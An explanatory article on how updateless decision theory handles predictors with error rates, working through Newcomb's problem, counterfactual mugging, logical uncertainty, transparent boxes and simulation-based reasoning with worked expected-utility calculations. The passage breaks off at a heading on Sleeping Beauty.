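# How updateless decision theory assigns probabilities when a predictor relies on an imperfect computation

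## What is updateless decision theory, and where do probabilities enter it?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows UDT picks a policy, which is a rule that fixes an act for every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, meaning the probabilities it held before making the observations, and then follows that policy whatever it observes. In most theories of rational choice, an agent first replaces its prior with the probabilities given what it has observed, which is called conditioning or updating, and then picks the act that looks best. UDT is called updateless because it omits the updating step.

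In most problems the omission doesn't affect what the agent does, but it can when somebody else acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. The computation that produces the forecast can go wrong. To allow for such errors, the agent needs probabilities for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and it is not obvious what those probabilities should be.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were 99% correct has already put the million in box B if and only if the predictor forecast that the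 agent would one-box. Dollars stand for utility.

The two standard theories lead to opposite choices. A causal decision theorist considers only what her act causes. The predictor has already acted, so the probability p that box B is full is the same whatever she does now. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist calculates the expected payoff conditional on each choice. Given one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, for an expected 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So she takes one box. Both theorists maximise expected utility over the same payoffs, but they disagree about whether the probability of a full box may differ between the two options.

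A UDT agent sides with one-boxing here, provided that it takes the prediction to vary with its policy. (How accurate the predictor has to be is a matter of the error rate, the probability that a computation returns the wrong answer.)

### Dai's formula

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and must choose an output. The choice affects how every program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine runs, as well as every program that contains a logically equivalent subroutine, even one written by somebody else. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains the algorithm, so choosing an output amounts to choosing how a set of programs will run.

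In Dai's first version, later called UDT1, the agent looks for the best output to the particular input it has received. In 2010 Dai changed this, and in UDT1.1 the agent looks for the best policy as a whole. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions with the motivation stripped away. For every policy f, a UDT1.1 agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

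and adopts a policy f* for which this number is highest. The symbols mean the following:

- f is a policy, a function that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. It ranges over the policies that the agent may, for all it knows, be implementing.
- E is a list ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ with one entry for each of the programs P₁, P₂, … that the agent cares about. The entry Eᵢ is an execution history of Pᵢ, a record of how that program runs.
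- U(E) is the utility, a real number, that the agent attaches to the programs' running in that way.
- M(f, E) is the probability that every program Pᵢ would have the history Eᵢ if the agent were to implement f. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". For each f its values are non-negative and sum to one.

When an input x arrives, the agent returns f*(x). The search for f* doesn't use x, so the agent can do it once and keep the result.

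An example in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows why Dai moved from single outputs to policies. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT1 agent assigns probability q to choosing $10 in the other case, and treats the two choices as independent. Choosing $10 then has an expected payoff of 10q dollars and choosing $20 has one of 20(1 − q), so the agent chooses $10 whenever q exceeds two thirds. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four policies that assign a choice to each side of the coin. Always choosing $20 pays $20, always choosing $10 pays $10, and the other two policies pay nothing, so it always chooses $20.

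The formula does not use a probability updated on x. Probabilities can enter through M or, perhaps surprisingly, through U. Dai allows preferences over several programs at once, and notes that if the agent's preferences about one program are independent of what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility for each can represent them. He treats a coin toss this way, using the two probabilities of 1/2 as weights in the agent's goal, so the mathematical intuition only has to determine what a predictor will do. Putting those probabilities in M instead would give the same best policy, because the formula multiplies M and U.

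UDT's choices depend largely on M, which neither Dai nor McAllister defines further. McAllister points out that Dai does not explain how the mathematical intuition works, and that the formalism does not even specify how much access the intuition has to the programs' source code. In this respect, UDT takes probabilities as an input, so two agents can both follow it exactly and choose differently because their Ms differ.

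Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is closely related to updateless decision theory. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best results. Its model of the world includes a variable for that output and a graph of what depends on it. The agent sets the variable to each possible act in turn, recomputes everything downstream, and compares expected utilities. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast is downstream of the function, so the agent gets the same figures as an evidential decision theorist, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. An observation changes which variable the agent sets, but the agent does not condition its model on the observation.

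The published FDT formula ranges over acts, though Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version ranges over policies, as UDT1.1 does. The remaining difference between the theories is mainly in how they get the probabilities. FDT requires a graph of logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to construct one from observation and experiment. LessWrong's article on UDT quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse this reliance on graphs and instead hopes for something closer to evidential conditioning on a distribution that represents uncertainty about logic.

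### When conditioning gives the same answer

It is possible to say fairly exactly when leaving out the update makes a difference. Suppose the agent will make one observation o from a finite set. Let p(o) be the prior probability of o, and let v(o, a) be the expected utility given that the agent observes o and then does a. Assume that p(o) is the same under every policy, and that what the agent gets after o depends on its policy only through f(o), the act it takes after o. Grouping the terms of Dai's sum by observation then gives

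EU(f) = Σ p(o) · v(o, f(o)), summed over all o.

Each act f(o) appears in one term and no other. Changing it leaves the rest of the sum alone, so the agent can maximise the whole by maximising term by term. Within a term, p(o) is a constant, and multiplying by a positive constant does not change which act comes out on top. The best f(o) is therefore whichever act a has the highest v(o, a). But v(o, a) is just the expected utility that an agent computes after conditioning on o. Ties aside, the two procedures pick the same act after every observation that has a positive prior probability. (Where p(o) is zero, the prior expected value is indifferent between all acts.)

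In an example from Dai's post, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The agent tries to maximise its average logarithmic score, where stating r earns log r if the ball is red and log(1 − r) if it is white. The draws do not depend on what the agent says, and its score on each draw depends only on what it says before that draw, so it can choose the best answer for each history separately. When a fraction c of the remaining balls is red, the agent maximises c · log r + (1 − c) · log(1 − r), which is highest at r = c. It therefore says 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the first two were red. These are the conditional probabilities, although the agent never conditioned on anything. In UDT, betting odds, the odds at which an agent accepts a bet, also result from the choice of policy,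 and in a problem of this sort they match the odds of an agent that updates.

Now let the payoff after one observation depend also on what the agent would do after another. With two observations, 1 and 2, the sum might be

EU(f) = p(1) · v₁(f(1), f(2)) + p(2) · v₂(f(2)).

The act f(2) appears in both terms, so the UDT agent can no longer choose it by looking at the second term alone. An agent that conditions on observing 2 gives the first term probability zero, so it still chooses by the second term alone. Suppose that after observation 2, act b is better than act a by an amount d, but being disposed to do a there raises the payoff after observation 1 by g. The conditioning agent does b. The UDT agent does a if p(1) · g is greater than p(2) · d, and otherwise does b. The link between the branches therefore makes disagreement possible but not certain. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*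 draws the same boundary, between problems where the payoff depends on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually got and problems where it depends on behaviour given any input at all.

The assumption that p(o) is the same under every policy can also fail. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a researcher who can predict a trading program perfectly and has written a virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher deploys the virus only on becoming quite sure that the program will pay. A program that sees the virus and conditions on it pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. But if its policy were to refuse, the researcher would never deploy the virus, so the probability of seeing the virus depends on the policy.

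Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy selection outperforms conditioning whenever the two differ. This has to be true if performance is measured by prior expected utility, because the acts a conditioning agent would take make up one of the policies being compared. Much of the dispute is about whether that is the right measure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees the same idea behind Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, since they judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Someone who judges an act by its prospects at the time of acting has no reason to accept prior expected utility as the measure, or to be persuaded by a result that depends on it.

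Updating makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. The agent observes nothing that distinguishes one case from another, so the sum has a single term, and causal and evidential theorists disagree only about v.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes the case in which an updateless agent differs most visibly from both standard theories. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega appears, says that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again, so there is no reputation to build.

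An agent that conditions on tails chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. A UDT agent evaluates policies under the prior, where paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so it pays. In the notation above, heads is observation 1 and tails is observation 2, with g = $10,000 and d = $100. The agent makes no choice after heads, but its payoff there depends entirely on f(tails).

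Paying is hard to accept, and Nesov ends his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit really counts as winning. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, there is more or less general agreement that an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so. Causal and evidential theorists both refuse to pay once the coin has landed, so what they would commit to beforehand conflicts with what they then do. If Omega makes its forecast from a copy of the agent, a causal theorist will want to commit before Omega takes the copy, because her commitment then affects what the copy does. Once Omega has the copy, she declines to commit, even if nobody has yet seen the coin.

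The verdict also depends on the probability of one half, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 follow-up post on LessWrong, discusses where that number comes from. Omega has said that it tossed a fair coin, so each outcome had probability 0.5 before the toss. When the agent chooses, Omega has also said that the coin came up tails, so anyone who trusts Omega now assigns tails a probability of 1. UDT still uses 0.5. With a physical coin, it is at least clear which earlier probability is meant, because the toss had a known chance that everyone can agree on.

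Whether a UDT agent pays also depends on how likely its prior makes other predictors. In the comments under Nesov's post, a reader invents a second predictor, "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent gives probability s to meeting No-mega and 1 − s to meeting Omega. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − s) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth s × $10,000. Paying is better only if s is below 99/299, or about 33%, so the claim that UDT agents pay is true only of agents with certain priors. Another commenter objects that an agent which already knows it is facing Omega has updated on something, and might as well update on the coin too. The definition of UDT doesn't specify how early the prior has to be.

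### Logical uncertainty

Much of what M has to weigh involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is already settled but that one has not worked out. For example, a person who has not computed the 10,000th digit of pi can reasonably be unsure whether it is odd or even, although the digit, unlike the result of a coin flip, could not have turned out differently. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because its usual axioms give every logical truth probability 1. An agent that obeyed them perfectly would already know the digit.

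UDT needs an account of logical uncertainty even in problems that don't involve pi. A deterministic agent's own policy is a mathematical fact about its code, so when the agent evaluates M(f, E) for a policy it will turn out not to have, it is estimating what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares take some comfort from the way mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, without knowing whether that supposition is a contradiction. But they say they have no definition of conditional probability that works with false logical sentences. Dai listed logical uncertainty as an open problem in his first post, and described maximising expected utility over it as a placeholder until somebody solved it. LessWrong's article, last edited in January 2025, still says that nobody has properly formalised it.

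### Two kinds of imperfect computation

A predictor may compute the agent's choice and get it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, but a cosmic ray may have hit a circuit. The possibility of such errors makes the prediction depend less on the agent's policy, but some dependence remains. This policy dependence matters for the choice, and it is measured by how much the probability of a given prediction changes when the agent's policy changes. With the 99% predictor of Newcomb's problem, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the probability of a one-boxing forecast from 0.01 to 0.99, a change of 0.98. Dai's version of counterfactual mugging also allows for an unreliable Omega. His agent has to inspect the prediction program and estimate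 its accuracy, and it pays if paying makes a forecast of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". At Nesov's stakes, half of $10,000 times the change in probability has to exceed half of $100, so any change above one percentage point is enough.

A predictor may also compute a mathematical fact and get it wrong. In the logical version of the mugging, Omega computes the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If it miscalculates, it may ask for the $100 when it should have handed out the $10,000. The agent's policy can't affect the digit and is very unlikely to affect how reliable the arithmetic is. The agent needs a logical prior, which is the probability it assigns to each parity before working out the digit, and also a probability that Omega's result is wrong.

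Both kinds of error can occur in a single problem, and M then has to cover them together. Let t be the true parity of the digit, r the parity that Omega's computation returns, and k the act that Omega forecasts. If the two computations fail independently, the probability of the combination under policy f is

M(f; t, r, k) = L(t) · C(r | t) · Q(k | f),

where L is the logical prior, C gives the reliability of Omega's arithmetic and Q the reliability of its forecast. The policy appears only in Q. It may seem arbitrary to treat the factors so differently, given that a deterministic agent's choice is a mathematical fact just as much as a digit of pi is. The difference is that the agent settles the first fact by deliberating, and can only find out the second.

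## How does the predictor's error rate change the choice in Newcomb's problem?

In Newcomb's problem the agent compares only two policies, so two numbers describe the predictor's reliability. Let a be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent's policy is to one-box. Let b be the probability that it forecasts one-boxing if the agent's policy is to two-box. The predictor puts the million in box B whenever it forecasts one-boxing, which gives

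EU(one-box) = a × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = b × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing is better when (a − b) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when a − b, the policy dependence of the forecast, exceeds 0.001. A UDT agent therefore gives up a sure $1,000 if doing so raises the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. With other prizes, the threshold is the small prize divided by the large one.

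If the predictor is right with the same probability R under both policies, then a = R and b = 1 − R. The condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) gives the same threshold, with evidential decision theory recommending one-boxing above 50.05%. People's intuitions don't match this threshold very closely. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, while Neal thinks many people would still take one. At 60%, the expected payoff is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing.

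One-boxing can be the better choice even when a and b are both small. If a predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 1% of one-boxers and 0.5% of two-boxers, one-boxing has an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing $6,000. A UDT agent therefore one-boxes, even though 99% of one-boxers get nothing.

### Why accuracy alone does not settle the choice

Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first thought that almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, and that a predictor could therefore be right about 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everybody. Stalnaker later admitted he was wrong about people, but the predictor he imagined is a good test case.

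Suppose that 90% of a population two-boxes and the predictor always predicts two-boxing. The predictor is right 90% of the time, but box B is empty whatever the agent's policy is. One-boxing therefore pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so a UDT agent two-boxes. If the predictor instead correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the same agent one-boxes.

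If a fraction w of the population one-boxes, the predictor's overall accuracy is

w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b).

Setting w to 0.1 and the accuracy to 0.9 gives a = 9b. Predictors with the same 90% accuracy can therefore have any value of a − b from 0, if they never vary their forecast, to 8/9, if they recognise every one-boxer and mistake one two-boxer in nine for a one-boxer. According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a high overall accuracy leaves the solution indeterminate for this reason. Stating the accuracy separately for each act avoids this problem. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory can use these separate figures because, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains, Jeffrey added a table giving the probability of each state given each act.

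The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave participants both numbers in a 1992 experiment. They told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. They said that 92% of the people who took only box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The other box held 20 points. With these figures, a − b is 0.75, far above the threshold of 20/250, or 0.08. In the experiment, 65% of the participants took only box B.

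### Predictors that go by the kind of person

Even separate frequencies for one-boxers and two-boxers can mislead a UDT agent, because a and b have to describe what would happen under its own two policies. Neal shows how a predictor could do well without modelling anyone's reasoning. It sorts people into categories, using facts such as birthplace, height or brain volume, and finds how often people in each category one-box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

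Across the whole population, a − b appears to be 0.54. Within each category, however, the chance of a one-boxing forecast is the same whatever the person does. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't know her category treats her choice as evidence of it. She one-boxes because she expects $770,000 from one-boxing and $231,000 from two-boxing. If she learns her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so she two-boxes. Neal, who defends causal decision theory, thinks she should two-box in both cases.

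A UDT agent's choice here depends on its mathematical intuition M, and the closest thing to an answer comes from a dispute about functional decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects that the theory does not recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing is supposed to motivate it. In his example, the predictor bases its forecast on nationality, since Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* agrees that the theory recommends two-boxing in such cases but denies that this is a failure. The forecast does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

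UDT probably gives the same answer. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that the two theories are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition, but find that their intended notions of dependence appear to be the same. If they are, a equals b for the nationality predictor, and a UDT agent two-boxes.

The case is less clear if the Scots one-box because they reason as the agent does. The predictor's survey would then have sampled the agent's way of reasoning, so its forecast would depend somewhat on the choice that reasoning leads to. A shift in the forecast of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make one-boxing better, so a UDT agent would need to be quite confident that no such link exists before taking both boxes.

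An agent may also have reason to think that a predictor's record doesn't apply to it. As Neal points out, someone who faces a predictor that is right 90% of the time can believe she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population. This is much harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

MacAskill also objects that small changes in the world can flip functional decision theory's advice. A flip does little harm if the advantage of one-boxing, $1,000,000 × (a − b) − $1,000, passes smoothly through zero, because an agent close to that threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. The objection is stronger if a process either counts as a version of the agent's algorithm or doesn't, with nothing in between, because a − b itself would then jump.

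### Three ways for a forecast to go wrong

If the predictor tries to compute the agent's choice, the effect of its error rate on a − b depends on what happens when the computation fails.

The predictor might compute the choice correctly, after which noise reverses the result with probability e. One-boxers then get a one-boxing forecast with probability 1 − e and two-boxers get one with probability e, so a − b = 1 − 2e. The difference falls by 2e because each reversal replaces a correct forecast with the opposite one. The agent one-boxes if e is below 49.95%.

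Alternatively, the predictor simulates the agent, and guesses if the simulation fails. Let s be the probability of failure and g the probability that the guess is "one-box". Then a = (1 − s) + s × g and b = s × g. The guess adds the same amount to both, so a − b = 1 − s, however biased the guess is. The agent should one-box as long as the simulation works more than once in a thousand attempts. If the guess is a fair coin toss, the predictor is right with probability 1 − s/2, and from the outside it looks exactly like one whose forecasts suffer noise at half that failure rate. (A 75%-accurate predictor, for example, can be one that simulates successfully half the time and otherwise tosses a coin.)

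A predictor might also run a copy of the agent's algorithm that has become corrupted. Let c be the probability of corruption, and let a′ and b′ be the probabilities that a corrupted copy one-boxes when the agent's policy is to one-box and to two-box. This gives

a − b = (1 − c) + c × (a′ − b′).

If the fault reverses the copy's last step, a′ − b′ is −1 and the result is the same as with noise. If the corrupted copy's output doesn't depend on the agent's policy, a′ − b′ is 0 and the result is the same as with guessing. But a corrupted copy may still follow most of the original argument, in which case its output depends partly on the policy. The table gives one example of each kind.

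| What goes wrong | a | b | a − b | One-boxing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reverses 20% of correct forecasts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | noise reverses fewer than 49.95% |
| 20% of simulations fail, and the predictor tosses a coin | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | fewer than 99.9% fail |
| 20% of simulations fail, and the predictor says "two-box" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | fewer than 99.9% fail |
| 20% of copies are corrupt, but match the agent three times in four | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | always |

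The chance of corruption can also depend on the policy, which a single error rate for the predictor would hide. If the case for one-boxing takes a long calculation and the case for two-boxing a short one, a fault is more likely to hit the copy of a one-boxing agent. Suppose faults reverse the copy's answer 30% of the time under a one-boxing policy and 1% of the time under a two-boxing policy. Then the probability that the copy one-boxes is a = 0.70 under the one-boxing policy and b = 0.01 under the two-boxing policy, so a − b is 0.69.

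The agent can malfunction too. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's policy, but the agent's hardware carries out the opposite act with probability h. The one-boxing policy now collects the extra $1,000 with probability h, and the two-boxing policy collects it with probability 1 − h. The threshold for a − b falls to 0.001 × (1 − 2h). This makes one-boxing slightly easier to justify, because the two-boxing policy no longer guarantees the extra $1,000.

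### Uncertainty about the predictor

An agent rarely knows how a predictor's errors arise, and may not know whether it models anyone at all. Suppose the prior gives probability cᵢ to a predictor of kind i, with numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, and these probabilities are the same under both policies. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the agent only needs the average

Σ cᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ), summed over all kinds i,

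and one-boxes if this exceeds 0.001.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident that the predictor relies on something unrelated to the agent's policy, so that a = b, and assigns the remaining 1% to a predictor with a − b = 0.9. The average of a − b is then 0.009, so one-boxing raises the agent's chance of getting the million by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth $9,000. One-boxing gives up only a certain $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. It would do so at any credence in the second predictor above one in 900. A UDT agent can therefore one-box even when it thinks its policy very likely has no effect on the prediction.

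A contrary predictor, like No-mega in counterfactual mugging, lowers the average. If the agent also assigned 1% probability to a predictor that rewards two-boxers, with a − b = −0.9, the two possibilities would cancel and the agent would two-box.

If the agent first finds out which predictor it faces, it can choose separately for each kind. UDT then agrees with ordinary conditioning, as long as each predictor forecasts only what the agent would do when facing it. The calculation also assumes that the agent can assign a and b before deciding, which is harder if the agent is stronger than the predictor and can work out its forecast.

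### Transparent boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. An agent could then falsify every forecast by taking both boxes when it sees the million and only box B when it doesn't, which makes it impossible to stipulate an accuracy for every policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor fill box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box full. This forecast is about the policy, so it can have any error rate whatever the agent does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same rule, with a predictor that anticipates one-boxing only with some probability.

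If box B turns out to be empty, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, since the predictor doesn't consider what it would do then. Let a and b now be the probabilities of a full box under the policies of one-boxing and two-boxing upon seeing the million. The two policies are worth

EU(one-box if full) = a × $1,000,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000

EU(two-box if full) = b × $1,001,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000.

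In the transparent problem, one-boxing is better when 999a exceeds 1,000b. With equal error rates, this means R > 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%, slightly below the threshold for the opaque problem. The condition depends on the ratio of a to b because a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind only when box B is full, whereas in the opaque problem it always does. If a is 0.001 and b is 0.0005, an agent should two-box when it can't see into box B, but one-box when it can see $1 million inside.

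At 99% accuracy, the one-boxing policy is worth $990,010 and the two-boxing policy $11,000. Yet an agent that conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, because it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and the predictor's error rate no longer matters to it. Neal reports that supporters of both evidential and causal decision theory widely regard taking both boxes in this case as the rational choice. For a UDT agent, the policy affects the probability of seeing a full box. One-boxing raises that probability from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 under the prior. It also gives up $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the box is full, an expected cost of $990.

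Prediction errors make the UDT agent's decision to leave the $1,000 harder to defend. With a perfect predictor, one could say that an agent disposed to take both boxes would never see the million. With a 99% predictor, one such agent in a hundred does see it, and leaves with $1,001,000. The UDT agent leaves the $1,000 because that policy does better on average over the cases it considered possible beforehand, including cases it can now rule out. It cannot claim that taking the $1,000 now would make the million disappear.

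According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, decision theory blends into game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may not arise. This is supposed to explain why updateless theories can look irrational in some branches, much as refusing to pay a blackmailer can look irrational once the threat has been made. The comparison explains why the disposition is profitable, but it does not settle the dispute over prior expected utility.

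### An experiment with reinforcement-learning agents

In a May 2026 experiment, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues gave the predictor's accuracy directly to a program and checked what it chose. The program was an agent for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs choose acts to maximise reward. It was based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents that cannot put a single probability on everything. The agent keeps a set of possible evaluations and picks the policy with the best worst case.

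In their version of Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. One-boxing thus pays $10 or nothing, and two-boxing pays $11 or $1. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α).

This formula describes a simulation that works with probability 2α − 1 and is replaced by a coin toss otherwise. Setting p to 1 gives a = α, and setting it to 0 gives b = 1 − α, so a − b = 2α − 1. Because the small prize is a tenth of the large one, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2α − 1 exceeds 0.1, which happens when α exceeds 0.55. At exactly 0.55, the expected payoff is $5.50 for every value of p.

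The agent's world model contained the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and did not update on what happened. It calculated the expected value of each policy on a grid and chose the best. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it two-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55, one-boxed when it was above, and earned the optimal reward. Aryal and colleagues present this as an advantage over agents that follow causal decision theory, which always two-box. The result confirms that their program applies the a − b rule correctly. It is weak evidence for the infra-Bayesian part of the design, because an agent that knows its environment exactly has no worst case to guard against. Any program that maximised expected reward over policies with the same world model would have made the same choices.

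The predictor's formula is linear in p, so an agent gains nothing by randomising. But Neal shows that randomising may be an agent's best choice if the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations. Suppose the predictor runs a very large number of simulations, each with its own random draw, and predicts the majority result. It will almost always predict one-boxing for an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51, yet that agent also collects the extra prize 49% of the time. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

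### An agent that is wrong about the error rate

In all these calculations the agent uses the a and b in which it believes, and they may be wrong. A paper from June 2026 states explicitly how much a claim of optimality can depend on correct beliefs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes what he calls personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent picks the act that maximises the expected value of its own utility according to its subjective model. In symbols, the agent chooses the act x with the highest

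E(U(x, ε) | ε; m),

where ε stands for all the background factors that make this agent the one it is, U(x, ε) is the utility it would get if something set its act to x, and m is its model of the world.

Sjölander judges a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it. He proves that no theory does better than PDT by this standard, assuming that the subjective models are correct and that an agent's decision theory affects its utility only through its act. For PDT, correct models mean that the agent's expected utility for each act equals the utility it would actually get.

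Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory. The proof therefore does not apply, and a PDT agent with a correct model two-boxes. The predictor's error rate does not affect this choice, because the agent knows from the model exactly what is in box B, and taking both boxes adds $1,000.

Sjölander compares theories in Newcomb's problem using Δ, the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theorists to one-box, causal theorists do better when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. This applies the a − b rule to a change of decision theory across a population. Δ measures only the effect of people's decision theory on the forecast, so a mere correlation between the two doesn't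 count. If the predictor goes only by nationality, and changing people's decision theory doesn't change their nationality, then Δ is zero, and evidential theorists who one-box because of the correlation would each lose $1,000.

The optimality result therefore does not guarantee anything for an agent that is mistaken about the error rate, even in problems where the second assumption holds. UDT has no guarantee either, because it chooses the best policy according to its own prior, while the money it can expect to make depends on the true a and b.

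Shafir and Tversky's participants may have been in this position. The program they heard about did not exist, and Neal guesses that the experimenters always put the 250 points in box B. If so, the true a − b was zero, and everyone who took only box B, believing that a − b was 0.75, gave up 20 points without gaining anything.

A mistake about a − b changes the agent's choice only if the estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent that estimates a − b as 0.3 when it is really 0.98 still one-boxes and loses nothing. At the usual stakes, needless one-boxing costs at most $1,000, unless the predictor is more likely to fill the opaque box for two-boxers. An agent that two-boxes against a 99% predictor because it wrongly believes the forecast is independent of its policy loses an expected $979,000.

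## Can the agent reason as if it might be the predictor's simulation?

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the agent's act can't change what is already in box B. This argument assumes the agent knows it is facing the real boxes. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, the simulated agent also believes it is facing the real boxes, and its choice determines what the predictor puts in box B. Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* and Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) propose that the agent should be unsure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. It can then reason causally and still take one box.

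*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines when this kind of reasoning leads to the policy with the highest prior expected utility, which is the one UDT picks. In the simplest case, the predictor is perfect and runs one simulation, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to being that simulation. One-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's winnings if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if it is the real agent. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The agent controls either the forecast or the final choice, without knowing which, whereas in functional decision theory it controls both.

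FQXi's *Outside the Box* describes the proposal as always assuming that you are the simulation. A much weaker belief is enough to favor one-boxing. If c is your credence that you are the simulation, one-boxing is better when c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, which is true for any credence above one in 1,001.

This reasoning requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money, since the simulation will never spend the million and may cease to exist as soon as it has chosen. Cooper and colleagues build this concern into their model by giving the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, whichever position it occupies. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory likewise makes the right decision in problems with copies depend on how much the copies care about each other. At the usual stakes, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real should still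 take one box if, when simulated, it values the real agent's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent.

### Sleeping Beauty and the 75% predictor

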